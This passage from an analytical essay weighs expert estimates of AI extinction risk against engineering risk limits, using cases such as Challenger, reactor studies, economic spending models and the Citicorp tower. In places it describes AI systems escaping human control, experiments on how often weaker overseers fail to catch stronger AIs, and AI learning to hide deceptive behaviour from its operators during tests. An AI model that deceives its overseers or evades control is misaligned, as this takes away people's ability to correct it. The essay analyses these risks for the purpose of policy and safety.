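No laboratory would approve an experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. Kent compared the bound with existing radiation rules and concluded that, to be consistent with them, the risk should be at most about 1 in 10 billion a year, even ignoring future generations. That happens to match the limit that equal weighting gives for a meltdown with 8,000 deaths. He was criticising the cosmic-ray argument and didn't claim that the collider was dangerous, since the bound was a maximum and the actual risk might have been zero.

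Kent's method applies to the AI estimates too. The superforecasters' low figure, an annual risk of 0.0049 percent, comes to about 390,000 expected deaths a year in a population of eight billion. But Kent's figure is a maximum based on physical evidence, while an expert's estimate of AI risk is a best guess at its actual size.

### Tegmark's proposal for AI

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns for AI safety, wants AI companies to make a calculation like the one attributed to Compton before they release extremely powerful systems. He told The Guardian that his own calculation gave a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). He and three of his students proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that an extremely powerful AI escapes human control.

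"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested four games in which a weaker AI system tries to oversee a stronger one, such as by spotting a hidden flaw in computer code. It then calculated how often a chain of overseers, each checking a slightly stronger system, would succeed. At a gap of 400 points on a rating scale like the one chess players use, the calculated success rate was 52 percent in a debate game and only 9 to 14 percent in the other three. Tegmark's 90 percent probably reflects failure rates like these.

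The result depends heavily on how well such games represent the control of a real superintelligence, which nobody can test yet. It also assumes that people rely on that form of oversight and build the system anyway. In September 2026, Tegmark said that the probability of losing control within a few decades was "way above 50%" if companies race without restraint (CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). Neither figure is a probability of extinction. Ninety percent is 300,000 times Compton's limit of three in a million, but the comparison holds only if losing control is as bad as burning the atmosphere.

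A company that calculated its Compton constant would need a limit to compare it with, and AI companies generally haven't set one. Their safety policies mostly define capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon, and specify the safeguards required once a model reaches them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls such thresholds largely qualitative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy 7 percent for setting a risk tolerance, because the policy never stated how much risk the company would accept. The assessment recommended setting a maximum risk for each type of danger, stated as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths.

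Many developers instead look at marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they choose different baselines. If the baseline includes competitors' models, each release can add little risk while the total keeps growing. The regulators who set Concorde's limit avoided this problem by fixing the total allowable risk first and then dividing it up.

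## Whether an expert's guess and an engineer's failure rate are the same kind of number

Dividing an AI estimate by an engineering limit is informative only if the two figures are comparable. Engineers usually start from records of how often parts fail, but no such records exist for superintelligent AI. Giansiracusa raised this objection to the aeroplane analogy in 2023, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for it in 2024.

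### The case against using extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years, and argue that nobody would act on this without seeing their evidence. They think governments should likewise require evidence before acting on forecasts of extinction risk from AI, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts for their own use. They repeated the warning in 2026 under almost the same title.

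Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster who wants to persuade a sceptic needs past cases, a theory or a good track record. Car insurers have past cases. Their estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers they count, but that is good enough for setting premiums. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these helps to predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. This objection is largely sound, since Freitas-Groff's comparisons gave starting estimates that differed more than a thousandfold.

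Astronomers can estimate how rare civilisation-ending asteroids are without any past cases, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs as much computation as a brain, but even if they are right, that doesn't help predict whether people would lose control of it. Carlsmith's six steps cover the whole danger, but every probability in them is his own judgement.

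In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 percent or more. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found ordinary speculation, such as a scenario in which an AI accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

A forecaster with a good record might deserve trust even without good reasons for an estimate, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that scoring can't expose people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1 percent. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, showing which is better takes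 about a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

That result depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 percent to 500 unrelated events that each have a one in a million chance of happening. By her figures about five should happen, and the chance that none does is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 percent. A few hundred questions about rare events would therefore probably expose her. The real obstacle is that nobody can ask hundreds of separate questions about human extinction and wait for the answers. This is the lack of past cases again, so the scoring argument adds less than it appears to.

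Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. Two of their reasons are plausible. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the AI safety community. Their third reason is weaker. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of her range. But the rule rewards reporting the average of her range, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 10 percent, she should give a probability of about 5 percent. They leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want restrictions must defend their figures. Their list therefore can't show that the estimates are too high overall.

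The host of the podcast Doom Debates responded in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) that the essay gets the basics of Bayesian epistemology wrong. Bayesian epistemology is the theory of how people should revise their degrees of belief as evidence comes in. The criticism seems unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unique events can have probabilities and say only that nobody has shown these particular estimates to be reliable. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique or distant events can be useful for policy.

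Aryeh Englander made a stronger objection in a comment under the essay: the uncertainty also applies to the essay's own claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know this.

### Challenger

Engineers' estimates can also depend heavily on judgement. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven, because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals (O-rings) in a booster rocket. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had foreseen this and argued for hours the night before that launching was too dangerous. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

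Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The estimates for the main engines were just as far apart.

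| Who estimated the risk from the main engines | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

All these people were judging an existing engine with a test record. Feynman based his own estimate on that record and on a judgement about future failures. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A flight used each engine for about 500 seconds, which gave a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per flight.

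The managers had misread their own evidence. On an earlier flight, hot gas had worn away a third of an O-ring's radius. In tests, a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so the managers claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings weren't supposed to wear away at all, and that wear nobody understood could be worse next time.

The space shuttle flew 135 missions, and two ended with the loss of the shuttle, a rate of 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been under one in a million at the managers' estimated failure rate, and 39 percent at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

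The engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, recalculated the risk for NASA with 30 years of experience to draw on. She found that it hardly improved over the first 25 flights and eventually fell almost tenfold, mostly after the losses of Challenger and Columbia. A newspaper report, apparently on the same study, put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next sixteen and 1 in 90 by 2011, according to Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*. If so, the chance of getting through the 24 flights before Challenger was only

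(8/9)⁹ × (9/10)¹⁵ ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percent. Either NASA had been lucky or the new figures are somewhat too high. Even hindsight didn't produce an exact answer.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, a contractor during the Apollo programme put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home at less than 5 percent, which strengthened NASA's preference for careful design over numerical risk analysis. Six of the seven attempted landings then succeeded. An estimate of risk that is far too high can therefore do harm, because people may ignore later ones.

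Price uses Challenger to answer the objection that engineers have objective probabilities and AI experts don't. He says the difference is one of degree, since the Thiokol engineers had no large trials to rely on either. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the lack of comparable cases is a matter of degree. But the difference is large, because the Thiokol engineers had inspected worn seals from earlier flights, while AI experts have had no superintelligence to inspect.

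### The 1975 reactor study

The first full calculation of the risk from American reactors had similar trouble with judgement. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Hanauer, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, asked beforehand whether anyone dared to attempt it "till we really know how". Critics later attacked the study for its incomplete data and faulty calculations.

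In 1977 the NRC set up a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the study had greatly understated their margin of error. In 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and, in a passage quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE, said it didn't regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

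The consultancy Science Applications, Inc. defended the study in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*. It concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst nearly 4 times too low, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The two reviews disagreed about whether anyone could tell if the estimate was too high or too low, but both found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty.

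The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months after the NRC's rejection. The study had named small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident, according to an NRC history. Official inquiries then called for more use of the method, which had been good at showing how an accident would happen but poor at estimating how likely one was.

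### What testing can show

Testing a machine repeatedly, instead of calculating its failure rate, works badly when failures are very rare. If each trial has a probability p of failing, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 24 successful shuttle flights before Challenger showed, at that confidence level, that the risk per flight was below about 12 percent, which is consistent with both 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 9.

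To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without one, which would take a single aircraft about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft logs about 90 million hours in 30 years, by which time the aircraft would be due for retirement. If the failure never occurred in that time, the manufacturer could conclude only that the rate is below one in 30 million flight hours, which is 33 times the limit.

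In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied this reasoning to software. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from thousands of similar pumps, but a program fails because of mistakes in its own design, and a backup program may contain the same mistakes. They showed that, without other strong grounds for confidence, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t hours. They concluded that testing can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion.

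Aviation regulators don't ask for a failure probability for software, just as they don't for pilot error. Instead, they specify how carefully companies must develop and check the software. Engineers therefore avoid giving numbers they can't support, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but they still require other evidence of safety before they approve the machine.

Tests of AI have another weakness. Developers sometimes stage situations in which a system would gain by deceiving them. The former ExxonMobil engineer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that training a system to pass such tests may teach it to hide the behaviour from its operators. Ten thousand tests without deception would put the deception rate below 3 in 10,000 only if the tests resemble real use and the AI can't tell the two apart. There have been no trials of superintelligence so far.

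### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Since testing can't confirm a one-in-a-billion figure, people have to rely on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

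P(X | A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts a risk at 1 in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is wrong, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were. The overall risk is then

(1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/100 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/100,000,

which is 10,000 times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance of error. Ord and colleagues use a risk of 1 in 1,000 if the report is wrong, which gives about 1 in a million.

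A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed a flaw in its safety argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a collider disaster below 1 in 10⁴⁰, but the chance that he made a mistake is far larger than that.

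The correction matters much less for a p(doom) of 10 percent. A small chance of error might change that figure to 10.001 percent, Ord and colleagues note. Doubt lowers very high estimates. Someone who gives Yampolskiy's argument for 99.99 percent a 90 percent chance of being sound, and thinks the risk is 20 percent if it isn't, should arrive at

(0.9 × 99.99%) + (0.1 × 20%) ≈ 92%.

Allowing for doubt also raises an estimate of zero. Someone who gives Huang a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and puts the risk at 10 percent if he is, should estimate the overall risk at 0.1 percent.

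A calculated failure rate usually assumes that the analysis is right, whereas an expert's p(doom) is supposed to include every doubt, so comparing them directly makes engineering look somewhat safer than it is. Suppose real risks are typically ten times the calculated ones. People who believe they accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would then face 1 in 1,000, and Hinton's 10 percent over thirty years would be 3.5 times that instead of 35 times the calculated risk. If Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million is also raised tenfold, Hinton's estimate is still 35,000 times too high.

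Aviation engineers can also check their calculations against experience, but nobody can check an extinction estimate this way. Price estimates that there is about one serious accident per 10 million commercial flights. If the engineers' calculations were badly wrong, the error would show up in the crash record.

### Attempts to calculate the risk from AI

Some researchers are trying to replace overall guesses about AI with something closer to a reactor study. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that a modern AI system, unlike a reactor, can't be divided into parts with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways nobody anticipated, like a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

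Assessors examine a system's abilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to the abilities that would cause them. They then place each route to harm in a broad band of likelihood and severity, such as a power of ten, and write down their assumptions. When there are few data, a band is less misleading than an exact percentage, but choosing the band still takes judgement.

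*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, written by Jackson, Raman and colleagues after a workshop with 22 experts, compares two other methods. One divides a cyberattack into steps and starts from historical data. Experts then estimate how much an AI's score on a hacking test should change the attacker's chance of success at each step. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more likely, and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. The diagram's arrows can't form a loop, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

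Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models treat their quantities as independent, often without good reason. This is the same mistake as assuming that one flood can't stop both diesel generators. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be linked. Experts also struggle to give informed judgements when they have no data. The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced AI models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but specialists don't agree on what that is.

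These methods are most promising for dangers such as cyberattacks, which happen often enough that parts of the calculation can be checked. Even there, Jackson and colleagues say, reports of the damage vary widely and rarely record what AI contributed. For a takeover by a superintelligence, almost none of the calculation can be checked. A model of one might still identify the weak points, as the reactor study did, even if nobody should trust the total.

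### What follows from not knowing

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with many safety engineers that nobody can calculate the risk of extinction from AI, but the two groups draw opposite conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should reject policies that make sense only if the risk is urgent, such as restricting AI development, and choose ones that would do good even if the risk were negligible. The engineer at MIRI, who reviewed AI research in December 2025, says that mature industries don't begin an operation unless they can show that it is safe enough.

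The engineer used a risk matrix, a grid that sorts dangers by likelihood and severity. It groups likelihoods into broad bands such as 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, so the user needs only a rough figure. The engineer took a figure of 5 to 10 percent from the 2023 survey of AI researchers and had to enlarge the grid to fit extinction. The engineer admits that this figure is the total risk from a whole field, not the yearly risk of one project, and that it leaves out AI's benefits. But the engineer thinks that even if the estimate fell by a few powers of ten, the risk might still be the greatest anyone has taken since the Manhattan Project, and that a mature industry would halt at once.

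Sorting estimates into rough groups makes the difference between 5 and 20 percent unimportant, but it can't settle a dispute between someone who says 10 percent and someone who says one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a reliable way to choose between such figures.

Engineers also distinguish the risk if nobody acts from the risk that remains after precautions. The MIRI engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research by another 10. Starting from 5 percent, the best case is

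5% ÷ (100 × 10) = 0.005%,

or 1 in 20,000, still about 17 times the limit that Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb. The engineer knows of no major AI company that has published an estimate of its own remaining risk.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that anyone can define a "no precautions" baseline for AI risk. An asteroid will hit or miss if people do nothing, but AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable if only to sell it. AI without precautions is therefore not a realistic baseline, whereas a refinery's engineers can at least compare the plant with and without a particular valve.

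Each side says the burden of proof lies with the other. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Price places it on those who dismiss the danger, because ignoring a real catastrophe would do far more harm than a false alarm. He compares this to an emergency room, which examines many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones.

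Price's principle could justify banning almost anything if people are free to invent a large enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject those figures. Ord and colleagues have a better answer. Dropping a pencil could conceivably destroy the world, but nobody can say how, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Superintelligence is different because there is a specific account of how it could escape control, and no comparable account of how not building it would kill everyone.

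Aviation law requires the manufacturer to show that an aircraft is safe, so a regulator can refuse to approve one without knowing the probability that it will crash. Governments could treat superintelligence in the same way without trusting anyone's p(doom). But legislators wrote the aviation rules after many crashes, and engineers know how to test whether an aircraft meets them. For superintelligence, someone would have to decide what counts as adequate evidence of safety before there were any cases to learn from.

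## How much a given probability is worth paying to reduce

HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year doesn't account for what people might gain by taking a risk. Cost-benefit analysis compares the harm a measure prevents with the measure's costs, including lost benefits. It can justify spending money to reduce a risk that is already far below the limit, but it can also justify taking a large risk for a large enough possible gain. Economists have made both arguments about AI.

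### The value of a statistical life

The comparison needs a price for reducing the risk of death. Economists infer one from how much money people give up for small improvements in their own safety. If 100,000 workers would each accept 100 dollars less a year to lower their annual risk of dying on the job by 1 in 100,000, together they would give up 10 million dollars to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US government agencies set it at about 10 million dollars or a little more.

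Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points cuts everyone's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. For each person, that is worth

$10,000,000 × 0.001 = $10,000,

or about 3.4 trillion dollars for 340 million Americans. This is a single payment, equal to about 12 percent of one year's gross domestic product (GDP). At the same rate, a research project that cost Americans 1 billion dollars, or about 3 dollars each, would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 1 in 3.4 million.

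Multiplying 10 million dollars by the probability overstates what people would pay when the risk is large. Removing a 10 percent risk would be worth 1 million dollars per person, nearly twelve years of GDP per head, which most people could never pay. People give up luxuries first and necessities last, so each further dollar is harder to give up than the one before. However, the 10 million dollars may be too low for extinction, because it reflects what people pay for their own safety while everyone else lives on. Many would presumably pay more to save their children as well.

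### Jones's spending model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, built a model in which each extra dollar given up hurts more than the last. He started from Covid-19, for which he and two colleagues had calculated in 2020 that a death rate of 0.44 percent would justify giving up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic. Americans actually lost nearly 4 percent of GDP by cutting back economic activity in response to a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones argues that people made a large sacrifice to avoid a risk smaller than many AI experts' estimates, though he doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. The analogy is imperfect because people could avoid infection by staying at home, while nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk from AI.

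In the model, a typical American divides each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After ten years, AI either kills everyone or never does.

| Input | Jones's baseline |
|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | Half |
| Effect of spending one full year's GDP | Removes half of the removable risk |
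| Value of a life | $10 million, about 180 years of consumption |
| Value of future generations | None |

In the model, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. A linear approximation gives 40 percent of GDP because it ignores that each additional dollar hurts more and reduces risk less as spending grows.

The recommendation falls to 5.9 percent of GDP if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 8.3 percent if a life is worth 5 million dollars. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as today's population. Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, with the risk ranging from 0 to 2 percent. The average recommendation was 8.1 percent, but in a third of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was very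 low or spending did little to reduce it.

These amounts look too high for a 1 percent risk. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point. Jones reduces the value of a life to about 120 years of consumption, because the danger is ten years away, so the benefit is

0.0033 × 120 ≈ 0.4 years of income,

a quarter of the cost. The reason seems to be that the model measures spending in ten-year blocks and the value of life in single years. If both are in single years, the benefit shrinks to a tenth, and the model gives the same recommendations only for risks ten times as large.

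| Share of GDP to spend each year for ten years | Risk that justifies it in Jones's paper | Risk that justifies it with both sides in years |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% | 1% | 10% |
| 23.2% | 2% | 20% |

With the corrected figures, the model's optimal spending is zero if the risk is below about 2.4 percent, as it is in the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent. If Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is right and applies to extinction within about ten years, the model's optimal spending is still 16 to 23 percent of GDP. For the United States alone, 16 percent is about 4.6 trillion dollars a year. By one estimate, the whole world spent about 50 million dollars on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

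Spending nothing on a 1 percent risk makes sense only if money reduces the risk as little as Jones assumes. In his baseline, the first billion dollars cuts it by about 1 in 8 million, less than half the reduction needed to justify the spending. A few good research projects could plausibly do much better, and the case for spending the first billion depends far more on the quality of the projects than on whether the risk is 1 percent or 2 percent.

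### Growth against extinction

In an earlier model, from 2024, Jones asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI that raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. The answer depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called θ (theta). If θ is 1, every doubling of income is equally valuable. If θ is 2, people would gain no more from unlimited wealth than they would lose if their income halved, so they have little reason to risk extinction for faster growth. Jones found that fairly large risks could still be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality, since people who are already rich can still gain a lot from living longer.

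In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner compare a world without an AI takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, with one where AI takes over. If the AI shares human goals, growth rises to as much as 30 percent a year. If it doesn't, everyone dies at once. They calculate the greatest risk that a planner acting for all of humanity would accept, assuming the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year.

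Their model needs a level of consumption at which life is no better than death, and the published results correspond to a level about 47,000 times lower than today's. With θ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. The 10-million-dollar figure implies about 4.5 years, since Jones spreads 180 years of consumption over 40 remaining years of life. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with this lower value.

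| θ | Greatest acceptable risk, as published | Greatest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | About 0.001% | 10% |

Growiec and Prettner consider values of θ above 1 realistic and conclude that the planner would almost always refuse to build such an AI unless it was almost completely safe. That conclusion depends on valuing life at nearly 100 times the usual rate. At the usual rate, the planner would accept a 10 percent risk if θ is 1.5 and would be undecided if θ is 2. The case for taking the gamble also depends on extraordinary growth that never stops. If AI raised growth only to 5 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk at a θ of 1.5 would be about 8 percent instead of 20 percent.

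They also calculate how much people would pay to make the AI safe if nobody could stop its development. Even with θ at 1, removing a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. This is less drastic than it sounds, because consumption growing by 30 percent a year would return to today's level after about seven years.

Discounting has a large effect too. With θ at 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because at a discount rate of 3 percent, a year that far away counts only 0.28 percent as much as the present one.

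### What waiting costs

The opposing argument is that people also die if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation and will certainly die without it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a player who refuses to play is safe.

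Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence stopped ageing, everybody might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which would give an average of about 1,400 more years. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below 97 percent. An earlier model of the same trade-off was more cautious. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that people who cared only about their own survival should be willing to take larger risks.

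Bostrom then asks whether to build superintelligence now or wait until it is safer. If the risk is 10 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 1 percentage point. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people would die in that year, so building at once is the best choice in his model. He gets the 2.5 percent by dividing one death by 40 remaining years, as if people were equally likely to die at any age. But at 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. With that figure, waiting a year would save more people than would die during the wait, and the best delay under Bostrom's formula is about four years.

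Longer delays make sense in his model when the starting risk is very high and safety research makes steady but slow progress. If research is very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it achieves nothing, waiting doesn't help. Old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young, healthy people, who can wait for a safer system.

### When the verdict flips

The break-even risk changes enormously with the assumed benefit and with whose lives count.

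| Whose years count | Years per living person without superintelligence | Years per living person if it succeeds | Greatest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people, if it stops ageing | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| The same, discounting later years by 3% a year | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% |
| Living people, if it adds 20 years | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Living people, if it adds 4 years | 40 | 44 | 9% |
| Living people and the next million years of generations, if it stops ageing for the living | 1,000,040 | 1,001,400 | 0.14% |

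A 10 percent risk is worth taking in the first three cases and not in the last two. The final row assumes that the population would otherwise stay at today's size for a million years, which adds a million years of life for each person now alive. It also assumes that superintelligence would do nothing for later generations. If it made their lives twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to about 50 percent. But they could have the same benefit from a safer system built later. With a delay of 100 years, they would go without that benefit for only 0.01 percent of a million-year future, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points.

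Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003, showing that very long delays can be best if all future people count. In the 2026 paper he considers only people who already exist and leaves the case that includes future people for later work. He adds that his calculations don't by themselves support any particular policy, partly because attempts to slow AI down could backfire.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that this caveat is not enough. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish the case for haste first, since superintelligence may arrive before the other analysis is published. He also thinks Bostrom's paper misdescribes what living people want, because many care about future generations and few would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom considers people who value extra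 years less and less as their lives get longer, and finds that they should wait somewhat longer for superintelligence, but he doesn't model concern for people not yet born.

Häggström's strongest objection is about consent. A heart patient decides whether to have surgery, but a few companies or governments would decide whether to build superintelligence, and everyone would bear the risk. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. A cost-benefit calculation can't replace that consent, because it adds up gains and losses regardless of whether the people who might lose agreed to the risk.

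### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Counting future generations creates another problem. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The calculation works if the future could hold 10 million billion people:

10,000,000,000,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 100,000,000.

If governments took such calculations literally, they would rank almost any project with a faint chance of preventing extinction above ending malaria or preventing a war. Nobody could check whether the chance was one in 100 million or zero. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians treating this claim as a guide to policy. Philosophers discuss the general problem as Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward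 the next day. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

A 10 percent risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, counting only the eight billion people alive today, and even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent amounts to about 30 million. The case for reducing either risk doesn't depend on a vast future population or a probability too small to imagine. People routinely buy insurance and wear seat belts to protect against dangers much less likely than 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the 10 percent estimate is reliable, but that is a separate matter, since estimates of ordinary dangers can be unreliable too.

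A billion-dollar project that cuts extinction risk by 1 in 3.4 million has only a tiny chance of making the difference. But it would still prevent about 2,400 deaths on average among people alive today, at roughly $420,000 each, which is far below the $10 million that American agencies are willing to pay to prevent one death. Nobody can measure a reduction that small, so anyone who funds such a project has to judge it by whether its methods are likely to work.

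## Whether the estimates justify stopping or slowing AI development

A research project that might slightly lower the risk is easy to justify, but a halt to AI development is harder because it would require far greater sacrifices and affect everyone. Engineers face a smaller version of this choice when they find that a building or aircraft already in use exceeds their risk limits.

### The Citicorp tower

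In 1977 Citicorp completed a 59-storey tower in Manhattan on four stilts, each nine storeys high. A church owned one corner of the site, so the structural engineer William LeMessurier put one stilt under the middle of each side and used diagonal steel braces to resist the wind. In June 1978 a student questioned the position of the stilts, and LeMessurier decided to check the braces against winds that struck the tower's corners. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) reports that the city's building code did not require this check.

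Corner winds raised the force in half the braces by 40 percent, but they raised the load on the bolts joining the braces by 160 percent. Wind pulls a joint apart while the building's weight presses it together, and the bolts hold only the difference. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts hold 25. If the wind's pull rises to 140, they hold 65, or 2.6 times as much. LeMessurier had specified stronger welded joints, but his New York office had accepted bolts and left out the usual safety factor.

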